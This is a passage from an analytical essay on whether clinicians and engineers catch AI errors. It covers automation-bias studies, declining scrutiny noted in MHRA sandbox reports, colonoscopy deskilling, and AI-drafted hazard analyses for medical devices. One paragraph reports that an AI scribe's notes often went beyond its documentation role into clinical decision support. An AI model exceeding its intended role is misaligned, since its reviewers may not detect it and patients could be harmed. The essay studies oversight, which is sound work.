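If she always follows the model, the pair makes 75 errors, the same as the model alone. If she settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair makes 85. Suppose she keeps 52% of her lone errors, as the participants in the kidney trial did. The pair then outperforms the model only if she accepts fewer than about 30% of the model's lone errors. So the clinician and the model have to make different errors, and the clinician has to recognise which of the two answers is wrong. The audit can't measure whether she can do this until clinicians use the model, so Amoei and colleagues recommend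 repeating the audit at that stage.

One proposal is for hospitals to reject a model if the errors it shares with clinicians exceed, for example, 1.2 times the number expected by chance, with a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. This would be hard to apply. According to the proposal's own calculations, a clinician and model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Most hospitals could not assemble 20,000 cases with an agreed correct answer, let alone do so again after every major update to the model, as the proposal requires.

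A ratio can also mislead. In the example, the model fails the test but is right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinicians get wrong, so it could still prevent most of their errors. The decision seems better based on how many errors neither the clinician nor the model catches, and how dangerous those errors are. When clinician and model disagree, Amoei and colleagues recommend asking another clinician who has seen neither answer. In their example, this would require 140 extra opinions per 1,000 cases.

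No hospital appears to have published a table showing how often its own clinicians and a language model fail on the same cases. There is some evidence of shared failures in other areas. In a 1986 experiment, 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict. In a 2024 study of mammography, lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI.

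### Groups that did better than either

Combining people and AI can work when nobody has to judge the AI's advice. Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested physicians and language models on the same 2,133 written cases and found that mixed groups were the most accurate. Amoei and colleagues report that the models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled people's. Mixed groups benefit from this difference because their members are less likely to all make the same mistake.

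A much smaller study, *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* (2026), shows how such a combination can work. Experienced clinicians checked fetal ultrasound scans for a missing part of the brain and gave each scan a confidence score, which a formula averaged with the AI's estimated probability. Accuracy was 98.1% for the average, 96.8% for the clinicians alone and 97% for the AI alone. This is only an illustration, because with 100 cases a gain of about one percentage point is roughly one case, and the figures don't all come from the same set of scans.

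Like the earlier study of emergency physicians, both studies are stronger evidence for using clinicians' judgment than for letting clinicians overrule the AI. In the ultrasound study, the formula made the final decision, so a doctor who was certain the AI was wrong could only move the average.

### What written cases leave out

Goh and colleagues warn against concluding from these trials that AI should diagnose patients by itself, partly because physicians had selected and summarised the facts in their cases. Even when the AI in these trials worked without a clinician, it relied on someone having already asked the right questions, examined the patient, ordered tests and left out most of what didn't matter. Everett and colleagues write in their preprint that their cases "assumed, not assessed" these skills.

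Even in a live consultation, it can be hard to tell how well the AI would do alone. In the Madrid simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues, the copilot's main suggestion was right in about 64% of the consultations where physicians could see it, assuming it made one every time. The physicians put the right diagnosis first somewhat less often. But the copilot's suggestions were based on answers to the physicians' questions, and nobody knows how well it would have done by asking its own.

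The scoring may also favour AI. In the diagnostic trials by Goh, Everett and their colleagues, each case was worth 19 points, with 15 for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, and only 4 for the final diagnosis and next steps. A physician could get the final diagnosis completely wrong and still score 17 points (89%). A language model can write a thorough list in seconds, whereas physicians were trying to finish six cases in an hour, so some of the AI's 16-percentage-point lead may reflect more complete answers. This objection doesn't apply to the kidney trial, which counted correct diagnoses.

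None of these trials measured harm. Their scoring can deduct as many points for missing a harmless cyst as for missing a heart attack, so an AI could make fewer errors than physicians and still injure more patients, or the reverse.

Language models can now do some of the work that written cases leave out. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) describes systems that take a patient's history through conversation. It adds that treatment also involves choosing tests, considering the patient's preferences, and deciding when to wait and when to see the patient again. A model that diagnoses well won't necessarily do these things well. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 2,400 real cases in which accurate diagnosis did not guarantee adequate performance at gathering information or following treatment guidelines.

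### Evidence from real patients

Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those models are presumably now out of date, so the 33% is a poor guide to current AI. But the effect of realism is a good reason not to rely on tests that use written cases.

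By contrast, TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical* describes a study published in April 2026 in which OpenAI's 2024 o1 models outperformed physicians on six kinds of clinical reasoning, including assessments of new emergency room patients. Newer models may do better. Thomas Buckley, who co-led the study, called the performance "pretty astronomical", but said that AI was still very far from reproducing everything a physician does. A physician may need to examine the patient or look at medical images, and some of these tasks remain difficult or impossible for AI.

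The emergency room study compared AI with physicians, so it doesn't show how well physicians would have done with AI. The closest test of physicians with AI on real patients is still in breast screening, where ScreenTrustCAD found that one radiologist with AI detected slightly more cancers than AI alone. Mammography suits such a test because the image contains most of what the reader needs and researchers can follow the women for years.

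Buckley wants funders to start paying for clinical trials. A trial in a consulting room could run the AI silently, as Penda did, and compare its decisions with those of clinicians who can see its advice. This would put no patient at risk from an unsupervised AI, and independent physicians could judge which decisions were safer. But the trial could not show what would have happened to patients if the AI's decisions had taken effect, and the AI would still depend on what the clinician had asked, examined and written down.

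## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes, and keep catching them?

The residual-error model needs a realistic value for *a*, the chance that a reviewer accepts a wrong output. A good AI is rarely wrong, so some researchers plant errors to get enough to count. Others run a real AI on many cases and examine the ones it got wrong.

### Experiments that plant wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers told the radiologists that an AI had made the suggestions, but had in fact chosen them themselves. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The results, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also reports, depended on experience:

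| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong rating four times out of five, and very experienced ones did so more than half the time. These are upper limits on *a*, because a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and still pick another wrong category.

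The experiment is weaker evidence of how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so nobody knows how they would have rated the same 12 without one. Correct suggestions presumably raised their scores on the other mammograms. If so, part of the drop from 80% to 20% came from not having a correct suggestion, rather than from being misled by a wrong one. The 30% error rate was also artificial. Few hospitals would keep software that was wrong that often, and people who see so many errors may become more suspicious than they would be of a reliable product. Clinicians could therefore accept wrong suggestions even more often in practice.

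In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating, "unremarkable", in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers gave that rating 18 times without the AI and 14 times with it, and very experienced readers gave it 19 times in both cases.

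The inexperienced readers therefore lost a net 12 of their 19 correct answers to the false alarms, and the very experienced readers lost none. Some of that change may be mild doubt rather than a false diagnosis, since any rating above the lowest counts as an error. The result for the very experienced readers is encouraging, but it comes from 30 readings, apparently by only three people. It may also reflect the kind of error, because the false alarms included harmless variants, such as an artery that splits and rejoins, which an expert can recognise by looking at the marked spot. An expert shown only a suggested category would have less to check.

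Training physicians in AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect them from its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice.

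That 12-point gap is an average over all six cases, but the advice was flawed in only three. If the whole gap came from those three, the physicians scored about 23 points lower on each. But the comparison group had good advice, so some of the gap comes from lacking that help rather than from being misled, as with Dratsch's radiologists. The trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable to flawed advice after 20 hours of training, but it included no untrained physicians, who might have done worse.

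### When a real AI gets it wrong

Real AI errors are more likely to fall on difficult cases, while planted errors can fall on cases that a clinician would easily have got right, so the two test the reviewer differently.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, report results that look much more reassuring. Their AI, PulmoFoundation, classifies lung tissue from microscope slides. Eight pathologists each diagnosed the same 658 cases with and without it, four weeks apart, producing 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the AI. All eight pathologists improved, and the junior ones gained most. Pathologists who had been right without the AI adopted a wrong prediction from it in only 12 readings (0.2%).

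But 0.2% is a share of all readings, and the AI was right in most of them. It was wrong in 120 readings (2.3%), which works out to 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists. In 93 of the 120 (78%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. The pathologists caught the error in 26 (22%), hardly a better rate than that of the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study.

But the pathologists seem to have missed the AI's mistakes because they would have made them on their own. In 81 of the 93 matching readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Pathologists working alone therefore got at least 68% of these readings wrong, compared with about 17% overall.

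When pathologists were initially right, the AI's errors swayed them more often than the 0.2% figure suggests. Based on the counts, pathologists initially had the right answer in at most 39 of the 120 readings. They switched to the AI's wrong answer in 12 of those, or at least 30%.

It is also possible to work out from Guo and colleagues' counts what happened when the AI was right:

| Pathologist's final diagnosis | AI right (5,144 readings) | AI wrong (120 readings) |
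|---|---|---|
| Right | 4,778 | 26 |
| Wrong | 366 | 94 |

(These counts put the pathologists' accuracy with AI at 91.3%, slightly below the published 91.7%.)

The pathologists gave a wrong diagnosis in 366 readings where the screen showed the right one. In terms of the residual-error model, they accepted about 78% of the AI's wrong outputs and failed to accept about 7% of its right ones. The AI rarely made the pathologists' diagnoses worse, but their review raised the error rate from 2.3% for the AI alone to 8.7%. With reviewers like these, the AI would have to be wrong about 25% of the time before review reduced the number of errors.

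This isn't a good argument for removing the pathologists. The trial covered four questions that PulmoFoundation answered unusually well. On a different question, whether a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, it wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients when Guo and colleagues tested it in routine practice.

The simulated consultations in Madrid showed a similar pattern, and the four studies can be compared by looking only at cases where the AI was wrong:

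| Task and readers | Wrong answers with the AI's wrong output | Wrong answers without AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 80% | Not measured |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 54% | Not measured |
| Brain scans, inexperienced | 77% | 37% |
| Brain scans, very experienced | 37% | 37% |
| Lung tissue | 78% | At least 68% |
| Simulated consultations | 57% | 40% |

The studies counted wrong answers in slightly different ways. For lung tissue with AI and for both consultation figures, the table includes only answers that matched the AI's mistake. For brain scans, it includes any rating above "unremarkable".

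The gap between the columns shows how much the AI misleads clinicians, and it ranges from zero to 40 percentage points. The middle column is the better measure of whether clinicians stop the AI's errors, because the patient receives the wrong diagnosis whether the clinician copied it or reached it independently. By that measure, most of these groups let through more than half of the errors.

### A chatbot that left no trace in the notes

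In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for automation bias in ordinary hospital work. Their chatbot interviews patients before they see a specialist, then writes a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes after patients used the chatbot alone, compared with 4.4 minutes without it.

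Doctors in such a hurry might copy the chatbot's report. Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell notes doctors wrote after seeing a report from notes they wrote without one. The classifier did little better than chance and found no clear difference in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

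This is good evidence that doctors didn't paste in the chatbot's text wholesale, but weak evidence about whether they accepted its errors. If the chatbot suggested a wrong diagnosis for 4% of patients and doctors accepted half of those suggestions, only 2% of the notes would contain a copied mistake. A classifier that compares hundreds of notes would probably not detect so few.

When the researchers compared the chatbot's reports with doctors' notes, the diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases. Across history, diagnoses and tests, the reports and notes disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases. In the rest, the doctor had left that part of the notes blank. Agreement could be common because the chatbot was usually right or because doctors usually followed it. To find out which, researchers would have to identify the chatbot's errors and check what the doctor did about each one.

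### Do explanations help?

Clinicians might catch more errors if they could see how the AI reached its answer. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), the earlier-mentioned study of a systematically biased model. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, including one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

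Advice from biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the software also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. The highlights often fell on areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have alerted the clinicians to the bias.

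A language model can explain its answer in words, which may be easier to check than a highlighted patch. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for GPT-4's answers. In the study, 101 US radiologists each reviewed 20 cases, with a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked without AI. The others received a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

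| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI (95% confidence interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The last column gives ranges because Spitzer and colleagues counted wrong diagnoses that came with accurate text separately from those that came with inaccurate text. For the ranked list, GPT-4's accuracy and the last column refer to the top diagnosis.

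Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors. The figures support this when reasoning is compared with a ranked list, but radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The reasoning group did better overall partly because GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, and partly because they followed its correct answers more often. Their advantage persisted after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, so showing the reasoning probably helped, mainly by making correct advice more convincing.

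The radiologists don't seem to have checked GPT-4's reasoning very closely. When its diagnosis was right, they followed it 94.0% of the time if the reasoning was faulty and 90.8% if it was sound. They may have recognised the right diagnosis without needing the explanation, but a careful reader should still hesitate more when the reasoning contains a mistake.

The ranked list is the most worrying format because it resembles good practice. Physicians are taught to consider several diagnoses so they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five falsely seems complete, so radiologists stop looking for other diagnoses. That can't be the whole explanation, because the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of the seven cases where the top one was wrong.

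These comparisons rest on very few errors, however. GPT-4 was wrong in five cases when it gave a diagnosis alone, seven when it gave a list and four when it gave its reasoning, and the cases weren't always the same. One or two especially tempting mistakes could account for much of the difference between formats.

### Does scrutiny fade?

Each of these studies examined clinicians over a short period, mostly while they knew researchers were testing them, so none could show whether clinicians check the AI less carefully after using it for a long time.

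The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, considered this problem in its AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers to find out how existing rules apply to new AI products. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (June 2026) covers seven products. Manufacturers regularly counted human review among their risk controls, but MHRA concludes that it may be inadequate to treat such oversight as a "fixed" safety control. Users may check a product's outputs less carefully when it is consistently accurate and they have got used to it.

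Workshop delegates raised the concern about this decline, which the programme did not measure. They were discussing products such as TORTUS, an AI scribe that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A clinician must review each note before it enters the patient's record. In MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the company behind TORTUS writes that detecting invented content and other errors still relies largely on this review.

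The TORTUS scribe achieved a precision of 0.989 in real consultations, after a filter had removed some of the invented content, and 0.998 in simulated ones. Precision is roughly the share of a note's content that is supported by what was said. If a note contains 30 separate statements and errors are spread evenly, a clinician checking notes at a precision of 0.989 would find nothing wrong in about seven out of ten, and the rest would contain at least one error. At 0.998, the clinician would find nothing wrong in more than nine out of ten. Careful reading therefore turns up nothing more often as the scribe improves, which is the difficulty Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

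A precision of 0.989 may still compare well with what clinicians write themselves. Some of MHRA's experts wanted fewer than one error in 100, but the clinicians among them acknowledged they couldn't guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription. MHRA also wants manufacturers to consider how serious the errors are. Precision counts an invented cough the same as an invented allergy, even though the allergy is a more serious error.

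Precision also doesn't cover everything the reviewer has to notice. TORTUS is meant only to document consultations, but about 39% of real notes showed signs of going beyond that role, for example into clinical decision support, without its safety filters, and about 20% did with them. A clinician checking whether a note matches her memory of the consultation may not ask whether the software should have written a particular sentence.

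According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, delegates discussed another product, an NHS tool that summarises patients' records. Clinicians can edit and rate its summaries, but the delegates doubted that this would remain an effective safeguard. They attributed over-reliance to the software, the setting and work pressure rather than to the failings of individual clinicians. If they are right, reminding clinicians to be careful won't solve the problem.

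Companies can also reduce oversight on purpose. DeepX AI, whose software assesses skin lesions for possible cancer in pharmacies, used a workshop to explore whether it could reduce clinicians' confirmation of the software's outputs in stages, under a plan agreed in advance with regulators. The company did not remove any confirmation as part of this discussion. The advantage of a planned reduction over a gradual loss of attention is that everyone knows the check has gone and can ask for evidence that the AI is safe without it.

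To detect an unplanned decline, the delegates suggested monitoring how long clinicians spend reviewing outputs and how much they edit them. MHRA treats these only as indirect signals. A drop in edits could mean that clinicians are missing more errors or that the AI is making fewer. Suppose a scribe makes errors in 10 of every 100 notes and clinicians correct 6 of those notes. A year later, they correct only 2. If the company has improved the scribe so that only 3 notes contain errors, clinicians are catching two-thirds of them and reviewing as well as before. If 10 notes still contain errors, they are catching a fifth. Someone has to compare a sample of notes with the recordings to find out which has happened.

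Review time is also hard to interpret, because clinicians read faster when they know the layout. The shorter readings in the German breast-screening study may reflect easier scans.

Clinicians' attention to the AI doesn't always decline with use, as the coaching at Penda's Kenyan clinics showed. But that coaching encouraged clinicians to act on the AI's advice, which is different from catching its mistakes and could make mistakes harder to catch. No one seems to have followed clinicians for a year or more and compared how many of a working product's errors they caught at the start and at the end.

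Such data may become easier to collect. In September, the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended a staged rollout and continuous monitoring of new AI tools, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). To provide these data, the monitoring would have to cover the reviewers as well as the software.

### Do clinicians lose the skill they need?

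A reviewer can stay attentive and still become worse at spotting errors if she loses the ability to do the task herself. The most widely discussed evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software that marks possible adenomas on the screen helps doctors find them while it is on. In a trial of 685 patients described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it.

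Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied how doctors who had become used to such software performed without it. Four centres in Poland introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

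Other explanations are more plausible. The study compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the patients may have differed and doctors may have been busier. Critics pointed out that the centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. A tired or hurried doctor finds fewer adenomas whether or not she has used AI. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for some differences between patients, but that adjustment doesn't account for a heavier workload. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the study as a signal that needs testing and cautions that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

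Even if AI caused the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months seems a short time in which to lose that skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and searched less actively when it was off. Participants in the French kidney trial may have eased off too. Reduced effort might be reversed within days, whereas a lost skill would take retraining. The Polish study can't show which occurred, because it didn't measure the doctors' performance after they had gone back to working without AI for some time.

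A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them work without it. It would also need to include trainees, who, unlike the Polish doctors, may never have learned to find adenomas without AI.

If a doctor became worse at catching the software's mistakes, a clinic that always uses the software would barely notice. Suppose there are 100 adenomas, of which the software marks 90 and a doctor working alone would find 70. With the software on, she accepts all the correct marks and finds 5 of the 10 it missed, for a total of 95. If she becomes a fifth worse, about the same relative decline as in Poland, she finds only 56 working alone. With the software on, she finds 4 of the 10 it missed, so the total falls only from 95 to 94. The clinic would find out when the software broke down, or when a new camera or update caused the software to miss more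 adenomas.

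## Does engineers' review make AI-assisted device design safe?

Device makers rely on people to catch AI errors long before a clinician uses the product. Engineers take each new device through design controls, the documented steps for setting requirements, reviewing the design and testing it. Language models can now draft material for every step, and engineers decide whether to approve it.

An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, is a useful example. If the line becomes blocked, the patient stops getting the drug, so the pump has to detect the blockage and sound an alarm. The table shows how a company might use AI to design that alarm. The uses of AI it lists come mainly from Burk and from Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), whose *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* reviews research on language models in safety engineering.

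### What engineers check at each step

| Step | What AI can draft | What the engineer judges | Errors that review can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| User needs | Statements of what nurses need, from interview transcripts | Whether the nurses said this and meant it | Invented or distorted needs |
| Requirements | Measurable limits, such as how soon the alarm must sound | Whether each limit meets a need and a test can check it | Vague or contradictory wording |
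| Hazard analysis | Hazards, their causes and ways to control them | Whether each hazard is real, and how serious it is | Implausible, duplicate or unsupported entries |
| Code | The program that detects a blockage | Whether it does what the requirements call for | Programming mistakes |
| Verification | Test cases | Whether the pump meets its requirements | Requirements without a test, or tests that could never fail |
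| Validation | Plans for trials with users | Whether the pump meets nurses' needs in realistic conditions | Trials with the wrong users or settings |
| Design review | Summaries, and objections to the safety argument | Whether the evidence justifies moving to the next stage | Contradictions between documents |

At most of these steps, the engineer has a way to check the draft. She can compare a user need with the transcript and a test case with the requirement, and she can run the code. Hazard analysis is harder to check because nobody has a complete list of the ways a new pump could hurt someone.

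Gangopadhyay and colleagues give the example of a software change that affects how a pump detects blockages. The AI suggests that the alarm may now sound late when the drug is flowing slowly, leaving the patient with too little of it. They propose linking each suggestion to the relevant requirements, tests and complaints, and recording the assumptions behind it, to make it easier to check. One assumption here is that staff rely on the alarm to notice a blockage, and an engineer who knows how a ward works can judge whether that is true.

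These links help only with hazards that the AI has suggested. If it overlooks slow infusions, the tests may leave them out too, just as the tests of the chest X-ray program left out bedside films. Nurses might still notice the problem during validation, when they try the pump in realistic conditions, but only if someone thinks to include a slow infusion. Gangopadhyay and colleagues had not tested their proposal when they published it.

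### How good are AI hazard analyses?

*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes an early test that is now mainly of historical interest. Diemert and Weber asked a January 2023 version of ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. In each question, they named a possible fault, such as opening the inlet valve too early, and asked whether it could make the water dangerously hot. They both had experience with hazard analysis, and they judged every word of the answers.

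| Version of the water heater | Answers with something correct and useful | Answers with something incorrect | Share of words that were incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 11% |
| More complex | 20 of 28 | 14 of 28 | 17% |
| Most complex | 25 of 44 | 29 of 44 | 36% |

Overall, 64% of the answers contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something incorrect. Quality fell as the system became more complex. That is a bad sign for medical devices, since even the most complex heater was far simpler than an infusion pump. Diemert and Weber also found that reading ChatGPT's reasoning often gave them new ideas, even when the reasoning was wrong.

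However, the researchers had already thought of every fault they asked about, so their experiment measured how well ChatGPT judged possible hazards, but not how many it would have missed if asked to list them itself.

Later studies disagree about how well language models do this work. Siddique (2026), an independent researcher, summarises several of them in *The Competence Shadow*. In one from 2024, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. Another tested four leading models on automating a hazard analysis used in the process industries, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they produced were valid. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out analyses alone and found weaknesses in both.

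On the other hand, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that their software was highly accurate. (STPA is a method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system, including its users, control one another.) They tested the software on analyses that engineers and researchers had already built. Completing parts of an existing analysis is probably easier than deciding what it should cover, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, a study of car braking and electricity management, concludes that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention but could outperform experts if people design the collaboration carefully.

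The number of unsafe actions an AI lists also depends heavily on the model. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had five language models analyse an infusion pump, a car's emergency braking and a drone's automatic landing. On average, GPT-4o listed 45 unsafe actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. A model can split one hazard into several entries or include trivial ones, so the longer list isn't necessarily four times as complete. When the researchers reran four of the models, the number of entries usually changed little. A company that used only one model could therefore get a list of about the same length every time and take this consistency as a sign that the list was complete.

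Tetteh and colleagues reduce one kind of omission by having ordinary software structure the analysis. For every action that someone or something in the system can take, the software creates four slots, one for each way the action could be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip a question about an action it has identified. But if the model's description of the pump leaves out a relative who silences the alarm, the software creates no slots for that person's actions.

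Language models that draft safety requirements have a similar limitation. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, points out that existing methods typically start from a fixed list of functions and look up the risks of each. They can't anticipate hazards that arise when users ask a robot to do something not on the list.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues found recurring problems in studies that relied mainly on prompting a model: missed rare hazards, duplicate or generic entries, unstated assumptions and weak safety measures. They also warn that a model may do well on a published example because the answers were in its training data, so results may be worse for a new device whose design is confidential. Their review covers 90 papers published between 2023 and 2026. Few concern medical devices, and 26 discuss ideas without fully implementing them.

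### Why missing hazards are hard to see

An engineer reviewing a hazard list can remove wrong entries but can't see which hazards are missing. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a similar problem in academic work, where an AI-written review seemed competent at first but had left out eleven of the papers the researchers had assigned to it. The researchers could tell because they knew which papers it was supposed to cover, whereas an engineer has nothing equivalent to check a hazard list against. Siddique points out that companies discover unknown failures only through incidents, often years after finishing the design, and rarely share their incident records.

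Engineers who read the AI's list first may also become worse at thinking of hazards it omits. Siddique suggests four reasons: the list shapes their idea of what counts as a hazard, they spend most of their time checking its entries, they doubt their own ideas that aren't on it, and managers who see the AI produce a draft in minutes may allow less time for the work. In the experiments on automation bias, clinicians tended to overlook what the software hadn't marked.

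Siddique turns this into a formula, which for one engineer amounts to:

Share of hazards found = M + (1 − M) × s × H

M is the share of hazards the model finds, and H is the share the engineer would find alone. The term s is how much of her usual ability she keeps when looking for hazards the model missed. Siddique assumes that the model finds 65% and the engineer 85%. In this example, the list's framing leaves her able to think of only 80% of possible failures, she has 30% of her effort left for exploring, she keeps 70% of the ideas that the AI didn't have, and she gets 60% of the usual time. Multiplying these four percentages gives s = 10%, so the reviewed list contains 68% of the hazards, compared with the 85% she would have found without the AI's list.

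Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured these values in safety engineering. Some seem pessimistic. For example, an engineer with 30% of her effort left for exploring would probably find more than 30% of what she normally finds, because searches tend to be most productive early on. If she kept all her ability, the reviewed list would contain 95% of the hazards. So the same engineer and the same AI could do much better or much worse than the engineer alone, depending on how much of her ability she keeps, which is unknown.

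The formula is still useful for working out what a company would need to show. With these values for M and H, the engineer must find at least 57% of the hazards the model missed for the reviewed list to be as complete as her own. Checking that the listed entries are correct doesn't count towards that 57%.

### Comparing independent lists

Engineers can get some idea of what is missing if they write their own list before seeing the AI's. Suppose they list 30 hazards for the infusion pump and the AI lists 40, with 24 on both lists. Together they have found 46 different hazards (30 + 40 − 24). Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population from two overlapping samples, and the same calculation works here:

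Estimated total = 30 × 40 / 24 = 50

The AI found 24 of the engineers' 30 hazards, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the hazards, the 40 it found imply a total of 50. The two lists together contain 46 different hazards, so about four are missing from both.

This estimate works only if the engineers haven't seen the AI's list. Suppose they start with the AI's 40 hazards, accept them all and add two. Their list has 42 hazards and shares 40 with the AI's, so the formula estimates a total of 42 × 40 / 40 = 42. Nothing appears to be missing, but only because the engineers copied the AI's list.

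Even with separate lists, the estimate is too low if the engineers and the AI miss the same hazards. Suppose the pump has 60 hazards, including 10 that neither would ever think of. The two lists and the estimate of 50 would not change, but 14 hazards would be missing from both lists instead of four. The radiologist and the chest X-ray program had the same problem with faint collapses.

Engineers and AI are likely to miss the same hazards when they learn from the same documents. In *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025), a case study of a syringe pump, the hazard analysis drew on an existing hazard document for a generic infusion pump. It considered only hazards from software, hardware or how people operate the pump, which may be reasonable for a study of the pump's user interface. But a language model trained on the same kind of document might leave out the same hazards, and the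 agreement between its list and the engineers' list would look reassuring.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If four of the 24 shared hazards are worded so differently that nobody recognises them as the same, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 60. Tetteh and colleagues had this problem when an early version of their software reported total disagreement between models that had given the same things different names. False hazards on the AI's list also inflate the estimate, so engineers need to remove errors and duplicates before calculating it.

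A second AI is probably a poor substitute for the engineers' list. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared how scientists and AI reviewed papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, versus 5.1% for a human and an AI and 3.4% for two humans. Of the points that only AI raised, 81.8% were correct. Finding flaws in a paper differs from finding hazards in a pump, but the results suggest that AI can add useful ideas to a human list and that two AIs are less independent than they seem.

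For the pump, the best approach may be simply to combine the two lists. The AI missed six hazards that the engineers identified and listed 16 that they did not. Someone still has to judge whether those 16 are real, but the engineers can do that after writing their own list without the AI's influence.

### Reviewing AI-written code

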